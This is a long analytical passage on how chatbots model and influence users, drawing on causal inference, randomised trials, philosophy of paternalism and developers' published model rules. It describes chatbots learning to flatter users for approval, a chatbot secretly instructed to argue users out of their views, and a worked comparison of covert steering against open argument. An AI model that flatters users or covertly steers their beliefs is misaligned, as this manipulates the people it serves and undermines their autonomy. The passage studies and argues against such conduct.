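Now the model does the counselling. It has no information about a new user, so it imitates what counsellors tend to do and happens to offer the exercise. That offer becomes part of the conversation, and the model then predicts text that would follow such an offer in the transcripts, where 77% of the clients offered the exercise were anxious. Its estimate that this user is anxious rises from 30% to 77% before the user has said anything.

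Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and trace it to confounding. The client's anxiety influenced the counsellor's offer, but this user's anxiety had no influence on the model's offer. The model should therefore treat its own words as an intervention:

P(anxious | do(offer)) = P(anxious) = 30%

The offer may still change the user afterwards, but it gives no information about what the user was like before. In general, if θ is the hidden fact, a is the model's action and o is what the user does next, the two ways of updating are

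treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × **P(a | θ)** × P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The only difference is the term in bold, which the correction removes. Suppose the user replies that they have been sleeping badly, which 60% of anxious people and 30% of others would say. The probability that the user is anxious should rise from 30% to 46%. A model that also counts its own offer arrives at 87%.

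The same mistake distorts the forecast of how often the exercise will help. If the exercise helps 50% of anxious people and 10% of others, it helped 41% of the counsellors' clients who were offered it. For a user the model knows nothing about, the correct forecast is 22%.

Ortega and colleagues show how the error builds up by simulating an expert who chooses among five slot machines and usually picks the best one. Imitators that treated their own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown they settled on a wrong machine. With the correction, they ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

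The error is small when the user's messages already show what a counsellor would have noticed. It is likely to be largest when the user writes little, because the model then has to guess the most. The error could also outlast the conversation, since some chatbots carry written summaries from one session to the next. If a summary records a guess that the user is anxious, the chatbot may later treat that guess as something the user said.

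*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error that makes imitators too cautious. In its card game, players who pick diamonds three times in a row always win, while those who start with a heart win half the time, whatever they pick next. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few players who start with a diamond pick two more. A model that imitates winners therefore usually starts with a heart, although it could win every time by picking diamonds. Similarly, a model trained mostly on text about people who abandon eight-week courses might avoid recommending one to a user it could help finish.

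Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes both errors in the limit, and they show improvements in small models playing simple games. Companies train chatbots on the chatbots' own replies, so current assistants probably make these errors less often than a pure text predictor would. But this training can teach a system only what the feedback contains. If nobody records whether the breathing exercise worked, the system may learn only whether the user liked being offered it.

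### Training on approval

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, and half of them help the user. Users give a thumbs-up to 400 of the 500 helpful conversations and 200 of the 500 unhelpful ones. A thumbs-up is then good evidence that a conversation helped, because 67% of the conversations with one were helpful, compared with 25% of the rest. If the company then trains the chatbot to get more thumbs-ups, and it learns to flatter users, every conversation might get one while still only half help. A thumbs-up would then no longer help the company tell which conversations were helpful.

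Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people start aiming at it. In its causal form, a measure U goes along with a goal V, but pushing U up doesn't bring V with it:

E[V | U high] > E[V | U low], but E[V | do(U high)] = E[V | do(U low)]

E stands for the average. In the example, thumbs-ups were an effect of helping users, not a cause of it, so finding another way to earn them did not help the chatbot's users. California's self-esteem programmes may have made the same mistake with grades. The optimizer's curse comes instead from random errors in the forecasts, and would occur even if the measure did cause the goal.

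In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how well first impressions of a chatbot predict its longer-term effects. They altered the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that trained on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmth.

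By contrast, attachment, measured by sadness at the end of conversations, rose over the month and was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. Yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. This could create a feedback loop in which people who have grown attached to a chatbot ask for more of the behaviour that made them attached, and a system trained on their requests provides it. The loop is a conjecture, because the trial didn't train a model on its participants' reactions.

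Not every rating was misleading. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the chatbot had been, people rated the warmer and colder versions the same, and no gap developed over the month. A company could probably avoid some of the trouble by asking about helpfulness instead.

The evidence on flattery is similar. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people had short conversations with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Yet participants assigned to a sycophantic chatbot over time became less satisfied with their real social interactions. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may explain the drop in satisfaction. Another possible explanation is that people who described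 a quarrel to a chatbot that always took their side ended up thinking worse of the other person.

### Chatbots that give personal advice

People can follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. In a randomised trial of 2,302 British adults, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, but the advice didn't improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers waited two weeks before asking whether people had followed the advice, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

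Some of those 75% may have exaggerated, and well-being is a broad outcome for one conversation to change. Someone who gets good advice about a difficult manager may solve that problem and feel no happier overall. Still, a chatbot's mistakes about what would help people matter more if most people act on its advice.

Other trials have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, an app called Flourish improved students' positive mood and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness. It also protected them against a decline in mindfulness and flourishing over the semester. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of these gains came from students feeling supported, or reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, rather than from the app's content. The app still helped students if feeling supported made them less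 lonely, but not if they only said they were less lonely to please the researchers.

Giving a chatbot more information about its users may do little to make them find it more helpful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot had a summary of earlier conversations for some people, a profile based on a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them, though personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not affect how likeable, engaging or helpful people found it.

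Evidence on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring political arguments to the listener added little, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. On this evidence, a detailed profile does not reliably make a chatbot much better at changing users, though it does make the chatbot's picture of them look more convincing.

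### Electricity meters and step counts

Trials avoid the problem of obliging answers when they measure behaviour directly. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get 233 students living in dormitories at a Beijing university to use less electricity and hot water. Every student got a weekly report on their consumption for five weeks. A third, chosen at random, received it as text and a third as an image. The rest got the image plus suggestions that a language model wrote using their profile, recent consumption and earlier replies. Each suggestion came with an everyday situation in which to carry it out and a familiar equivalent for the saving.

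| | Text report | Image report | Image report and suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in electricity use | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Fall in hot-water use | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

Students who got suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per day than those who got the text report, a gap of 18.3 percentage points in the share saved. This effect is far larger than those of conventional nudges in government trials. For hot water, the difference from the text report was not statistically significant, and the suggestions added almost nothing to the effect of the image report.

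The true effect on electricity is probably smaller than 18 points. Only 169 students had enough usable electricity records, and the 0.56 kilowatt-hour estimate has a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.0. Small trials that pass the significance filter tend to produce inflated estimates. The students also entered their own meter readings in the chat, although the researchers' checks flagged fewer than 1% of the entries they could compare.

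The trial doesn't show that the model understood the students' psychology. The other groups got no suggestions, so a standard list of tips might have worked as well. The messages included many plans and mentions of specific appliances, and someone who learns which appliance to switch off needs little persuading. The advantage over the text report also stopped growing after the second week, even though the messages kept adapting and students rated the later ones as more accurate and satisfying. Running the model cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in utilities, though prices for such models have fallen since.

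A trial of exercise coaching found a gap between what people thought and what they did. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people an app with activity plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as they exercised. For half of them, the app also had a language model that coached them, wrote the reminders and helped adjust the plans. After four weeks, people's belief that their current level of activity was good for their health had risen by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the coach and 0.8 points without it. Their satisfaction with that level had risen by 1.4 points with the coach and 1.0 without it. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app as those without it.

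The people with the coach didn't clearly move more than those without it. Across both groups, people walked about 1,700 more steps a day than before the study. The estimated difference between the groups was 692 steps a day in favour of the people without the coach (standard error 432), which chance could easily explain. A trial of 54 people is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers also didn't test whether the differences in attitude were larger than chance would produce. In interviews, most people liked the coach's gentle tone, but one complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work."

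Jörke and colleagues suggest that better attitudes may lead to more exercise in the long run. That may be true, but the same step from belief to behaviour failed in the research on implicit bias and in the climate simulations. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which conversations with a chatbot made parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV. The gain had disappeared 45 days later, and no group reported more vaccinations.

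### Changing minds and raising money

Political persuasion has produced both the weakest and some of the strongest effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. For some, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of that second group then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

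| | Change in opinion index | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Both columns show movement towards the side that the chatbot argued for. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect at all.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument. After five weeks, only a third had. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and still reached only 60% by the end. So part of the shortfall was a failure of delivery, which one can separate from the effect of the argument itself. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so

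effect on those it reached = 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

if the hidden instructions did nothing to people who never received an argument. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is a weak treatment (a median of 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open conversation), and people whose ordinary conversations offered more openings received more arguments but didn't change their minds more.

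The comparison is a little unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This subgroup wasn't random, but the result suggests that timing explains some of the gap, though far from all of it. The covert arguments also had an unwanted effect, as people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

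When people do have long conversations with current models, the models are extremely persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI systems moved people's views on British policy issues by about 14 percentage points. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them, moved views by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that let them practise against the AI.

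In the final experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a comparison group that had talked about something else. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group. The money was real, but it came from a small windfall, not people's savings. The researchers told the model to explain what a donation achieves because earlier trials had found that such information gets people to act.

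The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could hardly tell them apart, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied. Training a system on whether users felt they had learned something would therefore do little to keep it truthful.

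Most of the change faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But if someone donates, votes or resigns while the effect lasts, its fading doesn't undo what they did.

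These effects make it unsafe to assume that a model's influence on people will be weak. A forecast of no effect would have been almost exactly right for the covert arguments but wrong by 21 points for the open conversation. Correcting for the optimizer's curse can also lead to an underestimate. With w = 0.1 and an average effect of zero, the correction would reduce an accurate forecast of 21 points to 2.1, and a designer might then conclude that the conversation was too weak to need safeguards. The average has to come from trials of the same kind of action, because results from reminder letters help little in predicting the effect of a 14-minute argument with a system that can produce 300 words in a second.

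## What evidence would justify acting on a person

Suppose a chatbot is about to suggest a daily walk to an unhappy user. This is good advice only if the link between walking and mood is real, walking causes the better mood, and a chatbot's suggestion gets people to walk. The benefit also has to hold for people like this user, be large enough to matter, and outweigh any harm the suggestion does, such as making the user feel brushed off.

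Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The effect is real | Repeat studies, and trials whose plans the researchers registered in advance |
| It is causal | Random assignment, or a convincing argument that no confounder explains the pattern |
| This action produces it | A trial of the suggestion itself, worded and delivered as the chatbot would do it |
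| It is present in this person or group | Results for similar people, and knowledge of what the effect depends on |
| It is large enough | A precise estimate for an outcome the user cares about |
| It is worth its side effects | Measurements of harms and costs, and the user's own opinion of them |

The advice is good only if every claim is true, so small doubts add up. If each of the six claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, even though each step may seem convincing.

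Suppose a large trial of the chatbot's own suggestion found that people who got it were clearly happier a month later than people who didn't. The trial would show that the suggestion caused the difference, and roughly how large the average effect is. It wouldn't show whether other people would respond in the same way.

### Whether an effect carries over

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that "it worked there" is a different claim from "it will work here". A trial can establish the first, but the second also requires that the action can play the same causal role in the new place, and that the new place has the other conditions the action needs to work, which they call support factors.

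A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed young children and provided extra food. Children's nutrition improved. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mother did not change the child's meals. A programme that taught whoever controlled the food might have worked in both places.

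The effect of a walk also depends on support factors. It may improve mood because of daylight, company or a break from a screen, and a user who would be walking alone in the dark after a night shift gets none of these. A chatbot can ask about such factors, which the organisers of a national programme can't do for each household. But a trial that reports only an average effect gives little help in working out what to ask.

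When researchers do know what an effect depends on, they can calculate what it would be elsewhere. This is called transport. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when it is valid, and the simplest case is

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), Z = z) × P*(Z = z)

The star marks the new population, and Z is the characteristic that changes the effect. One weights the trial result for each group by that group's share of the new population.

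Suppose an intervention raises young people's well-being by 6 points and lowers old people's by 2. In a trial where 80% of participants are young, the average effect is

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = +4.4 points

In a town where 80% of people are old, it is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4 points

An intervention that worked well in an excellent trial would therefore do slight harm in the town. Its benefits and harms would cancel out where a quarter of people are young. A chatbot with access to a user's age could offer the intervention only to the young, without relying on either average.

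In practice the trial might not reveal any of this. Suppose it had 1,000 participants, half of them treated, and that well-being scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in each age group. The standard error of the overall effect is about 1.3 points, so the estimate of 4.4 points is clearly above zero. But only 200 participants were old, and the standard error for their effect is 2.8 points, so the trial can't distinguish a harm of 2 points from a modest benefit. This makes the estimate for the town uncertain too, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If the trial had included no old people, the formula would lack an estimate of their effect. A language model could guess it, but the result for the town would then depend mostly on that guess.

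The formula is also valid only if the effect within each age group is the same in both places. That condition fails if age was a proxy for something else. If the intervention harmed old people in the trial because most of them lived alone, it might do no harm in a town where old people live with their families.

### Correcting a model's forecasts with a small trial

For most of what a chatbot might suggest, nobody has run a trial. A company could run a small one, but its result would be imprecise. The company could also get forecasts for thousands of people from a language model, but those may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining the two:

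corrected average = average outcome in the trial − λ × (average forecast for the trial's participants − average forecast for a larger group)

To estimate an effect, one can do this for people with and without the intervention and subtract. Suppose a trial finds that suggesting walks raises mood by 2 points. The model forecast a gain of 7 points for the same participants and 6 points for 10,000 other people from the same population. The model is far too optimistic, but the difference between its two forecasts is still useful. It suggests that the trial overstated the benefit by chance, perhaps because the people who got the suggestion happened to be a little more cheerful already. With λ = 1, the corrected effect is 2 − (7 − 6) = 1 point.

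The model's overestimate cancels out, so forecast gains of 57 and 56 points would have given the same corrected effect. The number λ is the weight on the forecasts, and statisticians choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the forecasts barely correlate with people's real outcomes, λ is close to 0 and the result is close to the estimate from the trial alone.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of correction with the more common practice of showing that a model's answers resemble people's and then using the model in their place. Even if the model is biased, the corrected estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, and its margins of error are reliable. Resemblance doesn't guarantee either, because small errors can correlate with what a researcher is studying. In a demonstration by Egami and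 colleagues, which the paper cites, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The correction assumes that the larger group comes from the same population as the trial's participants, or that researchers have reweighted it to match, and that the model was not trained on the trial's data. The human sample also has to be big enough to measure the model's bias, and a sample that big may be enough to answer the question without the model.

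So far the gains have been modest, as they were in the Swedish vaccination trial. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, which narrows the margin of error by about 6%. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results from a related method that combines several models and falls back on the experimental data when the models are poor. In existing experiments cut down to 75 participants, this method matched the precision of the standard one with up to 20% fewer people.

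Researchers can go further and make the estimate unbiased even in small trials, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* shows for trials that measure outcomes for only some participants. "Unbiased" means that the errors would average out over many repetitions of the trial. Any single trial can still be misleading, and Hullman and colleagues have found that researchers don't always realise this.

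A more precise estimate of a treatment's effect doesn't make the trial's participants more like the user. The method in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) estimates the average effect among the people in the experiment, and applying that estimate to anyone else still requires grounds for thinking the effect carries over to them. Model predictions may help a little with this. In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025), they made it easier to detect that a treatment affected some people differently from others, although the test used simulated data modelled on a real trial.

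### How sure one has to be

None of these methods gives certainty, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the acceptable amount depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient needs far more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

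Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This would suit a system that only makes forecasts. But in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists face such decisions long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main case is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Experts who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and each choice risked a different kind of error. A model that treats "I can't be bothered lately" as a sign of depression has made the same kind of decision. A chatbot that also acts on its forecasts makes the final decision too, unless it leaves that to the user.

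A simple rule captures Rudner's point. Let p be the probability that an action helps, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

Here are three actions with invented values:

| Action | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a walk | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Withholding upsetting information | 5 | 45 | 90% |
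| Covertly steering a user's beliefs | 20 | 60 | 75% |

Most people lose half an hour at worst by taking a walk, so a chatbot can suggest one on weak evidence. The harm is much greater for some users, such as those who exercise compulsively, so a chatbot that sees signs of this needs much stronger evidence before suggesting a walk.

In the case of withheld information, a user with a new diagnosis asks about survival rates, and a model predicts that the answer would distress them. Withholding it spares them some distress if the model is right that they are better off not knowing, but if the model is wrong, they may make decisions about treatment, work and family without a fact they asked for. The required confidence of 90% is still too low, because it compares withholding the figures only with stating them bluntly. The model could instead ask how much the user wants to know, which would avoid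 most of the distress without denying them any information they want. If withholding is better than asking by only 0.5 when the model is right, the required confidence rises to 99%.

The covert steering also looks much worse next to an honest alternative. Suppose a user distrusts their doctor, and the chatbot believes the doctor is right. It could slant its answers over several weeks, or it could say what it thinks and give its reasons. If it argues openly, the user will reject some good arguments but also many bad ones. Suppose they accept the argument 70% of the time if the chatbot is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The benefit falls to 14 and the harm to 12. Covert steering then beats open argument only if

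p × 20 − (1 − p) × 60 > p × 14 − (1 − p) × 12

which works out as p > 89%. Being open gives the user a chance to catch the chatbot's mistakes, and this is worth a lot unless the chatbot almost never makes any. The example is also generous to covert steering in assuming that it would work. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments had hardly any effect, while a single open conversation had a large one.

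These numbers apply to one user at a time, but one model may talk to millions of people. If a million counsellors are each 95% sure of something, and their mistakes are independent, about 50,000 will be wrong. When a million users talk to copies of one model that is 95% sure, there may instead be a 5% chance that it is wrong for all of them. The average harm is the same, but a mistake that affects everyone at once is much harder to notice and undo. That is a reason to set a higher confidence threshold for a widely used model than the simple rule gives.

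### Waiting for a trial

One could insist that an AI system act on people only if a trial with similar people supports the action. A good reason to be this strict is that some well-meant psychological interventions have failed or may even have done harm. After disasters and accidents, counsellors used to offer single sessions of debriefing, in which people went over what had happened and how they felt. This sounded sensible, and participants often said it helped. But in a trial with burn patients that Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues published in 1997, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients already had worse burns, which may explain part of the gap, but later reviews of such trials found no sign that single sessions prevented the disorder. Forsyth's emails encouraging struggling students may also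 have done harm.

A language model can produce a plausible psychological reason for almost any action, so plausibility is an even weaker test for a model than it was for the counsellors. A requirement for trials is also easy to check, because someone can look up whether a trial exists. By contrast, a model's stated confidence of 80% may be of very little use outside the kinds of experiment on which researchers have tested its calibration.

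This rule would stop a chatbot from giving almost any personal advice, because no trial covers, for example, a 50-year-old night-shift worker who has fallen out with a sister. The user will do something anyway, perhaps on advice from a friend or a magazine that has no trial behind it either. Withholding advice can also leave users worse off on average. If suggesting a walk helps 30% of users by 1 point and makes the others 0.1 points worse off, the average gain is 0.23 points, and a company that waits a year for a trial forgoes that gain for everyone who would have asked.

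This is the argument for acting on weak evidence when a step places little burden on the user, is easy to reverse, and has the user's agreement. All three conditions matter because a small burden keeps H small, an easy exit limits how long a mistake lasts, and agreement draws on the user's knowledge of their life, which may include the support factor the chatbot did not ask about.

Telling people to try something and stop if it doesn't help protects them less than it seems to. People tend to ask for help when they feel unusually bad, and most would feel somewhat better two weeks later whatever they did, so they may credit a useless exercise. Even a careful user would struggle to tell whether it helped. Suppose their weekly mood varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and they randomly choose five weeks with walks and five without. The standard error of the difference in average mood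 is 6.3 points, so they could easily miss a real benefit of 2 points, or a real harm. An easy step can also take the place of a better one, for instance if someone with severe depression tries a journal instead of seeing a doctor.

The permissive view seems right for suggestions like taking a walk, and the strict view for actions that are burdensome, hard to undo or aimed at vulnerable people. The two views conflict less for a company than for a single adviser, because a company with millions of users could run the trial that the strict view requires. It could offer the suggestion to a random half of the users who agree to take part, and have results within weeks.

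### Influence without consent

According to a third view, evidence can't settle the matter, because even a true causal theory gives nobody the right to influence people without their knowledge. Suppose a doctor secretly puts an antidepressant in a patient's coffee. The drug works and the side effects are mild. Most people would still think the doctor had wronged the patient. Doctors need consent even for treatments with excellent evidence behind them, so the requirement can't just be a safeguard against treatments that don't work.

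The decision rule doesn't account for this, because it would permit covert steering if p were 99.9%. One could add a large harm for the loss of control, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it, and someone who holds this view would say that the chatbot had no right to trade away the user's beliefs. A chatbot that works around the user's reasoning treats them as a mechanism to adjust, when they had asked for help with reasoning or information.

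All communication influences people in ways they don't notice. A chatbot has to put some option first and use some tone of voice, and it can't explain every choice of word. A workable test for such influence is whether the person would object on finding out. Few users would mind learning that a chatbot had put the cheapest option first, but many would object if it had spent a month undermining their opinion of their sister.

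Being open about an intervention may also weaken it less than people fear. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want at the end of life, with one option selected by default. Some were told about the default and its purpose, and it still influenced their choices. This is one study with no real consequences for the participants' care, but it suggests that at least some nudges still work when disclosed.

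Consent can cover a lot of influence. A user can ask a chatbot to be a strict coach, to nag them about a deadline, or not to mention survival rates. They know what kind of influence they have agreed to, even if they don't notice each instance.

### What a paternalist would have to know

A paternalist overrides or steers people's choices for their own good. Behavioural economists have justified this by arguing that people make predictable mistakes by their own standards, so a well-designed nudge can give them what they really want. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, reply that nobody has the knowledge needed to design such a nudge.

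The paternalist first has to know what a person really wants. If someone plans to diet and then eats cake, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the plan or the act expresses their true preference. They may be weak-willed about cake, or too strict when they make plans.

The paternalist also has to know how strong the bias is and what the person already does about it. Someone who can't resist sweets may keep none at home. Pressure designed for people who take no such precautions would overcorrect their behavior. If outside help makes their own precautions seem unnecessary, they may drop them and get worse at managing on their own.

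Biases can also cancel out. Suppose a user is thinking of starting a business that has a 45% chance of success, and that with a clear head they would go ahead at anything above 40%. They overestimate the chance at 65%, but fear of failure makes them demand at least 60%, so they go ahead, which is the right decision. If a chatbot corrects only their optimism, they compare 45% with 60% and give up, so an accurate correction leaves them worse off.

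These things also vary from person to person, so research that measures an average bias doesn't supply them. Much of this argument applies less to a chatbot than to a government, because a chatbot can ask a user what they want and what they have tried. But it can get good answers only by being open about what it is trying to do. The argument also applies less to advice than to steering, because the would-be founder who hears both that they are optimistic and that they seem unusually afraid of failing can weigh the two for themselves.

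Rizzo and Whitman's opponents answer that some influence is unavoidable because every form has a default. This is a fair point about forms, and it helps justify choosing defaults carefully, but it doesn't justify adding influence where a plain answer would do.

### What developers tell their models

The companies that build chatbots have written rules on this. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the five values include human agency, which OpenAI defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. They also include care, which involves attending to the circumstances of the people a model affects.

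In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on paternalism. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. But it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user may later regret an angry email, for example, OpenAI says the model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The model may well be able to predict the regret correctly, but under this rule that isn't enough to act on.

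OpenAI treats manipulation more strictly. In the previous version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. That rules out the well-meaning covert steering in the distrusted doctor example.

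*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change. This makes sense when a user wants a stricter coach, but it is less reassuring when an app's developer makes the change, because the developer isn't the person whose behaviour the app will influence.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing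 without being paternalistic, and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution discusses a case much like the survival rates example, in which Claude may need to find out gently how much someone with a difficult diagnosis wants to know.

Both companies thus come close to the view that a chatbot should influence people only with their knowledge, while leaving plenty of room for open advice based on weak evidence. This combination seems sensible, though it does more to prevent manipulation than bad advice, since a chatbot can openly recommend an exercise that does nothing.

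Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic says something similar about Claude, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 now-old models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but followed some important ones less often, including the rule against political manipulation.

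## How a model could be trained to recognise the limits of its psychology

A rule requiring a chatbot to be honest about uncertainty is useful only if the chatbot can estimate how uncertain it should be. For training, epistemic humility is easiest to define as behaviour. A humble model makes forecasts that are as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and it takes that uncertainty into account when it acts. Researchers can check both without deciding whether the model has anything like modesty.

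A model that is humble in this sense can still predict large effects. It would forecast a point or two for a reminder letter, but a large effect on opinions for a long, open argument with a current chatbot, because trials have found one.

### Why hedging is not enough

If a chatbot ends every suggestion with "this may not work for everyone," the caveat doesn't help a user tell good advice from bad, because it applies equally to a daily walk and to a debriefing session after an accident. An expression of doubt is informative only if the chatbot uses it more when the evidence is weaker. The caveat also doesn't stop the chatbot from recommending the same exercise to everyone.

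In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps when a model talks about its uncertainty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and often removed one or both. The model had to answer and state its confidence. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

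After ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the average gap was 37 percentage points. Telling this model to reason about its uncertainty before answering reduced the gap to 34. Training with a reward for accurate confidence reduced it to 3, or to 9 when the researchers told the trained model to skip the written reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and reasoning about uncertainty helped mainly when combined with it.

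### Rewarding accurate confidence

The reward uses the Brier score. Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. Its average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For a given answer, the model can change only the last term, which is zero when q = p. Its best policy is therefore to state the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

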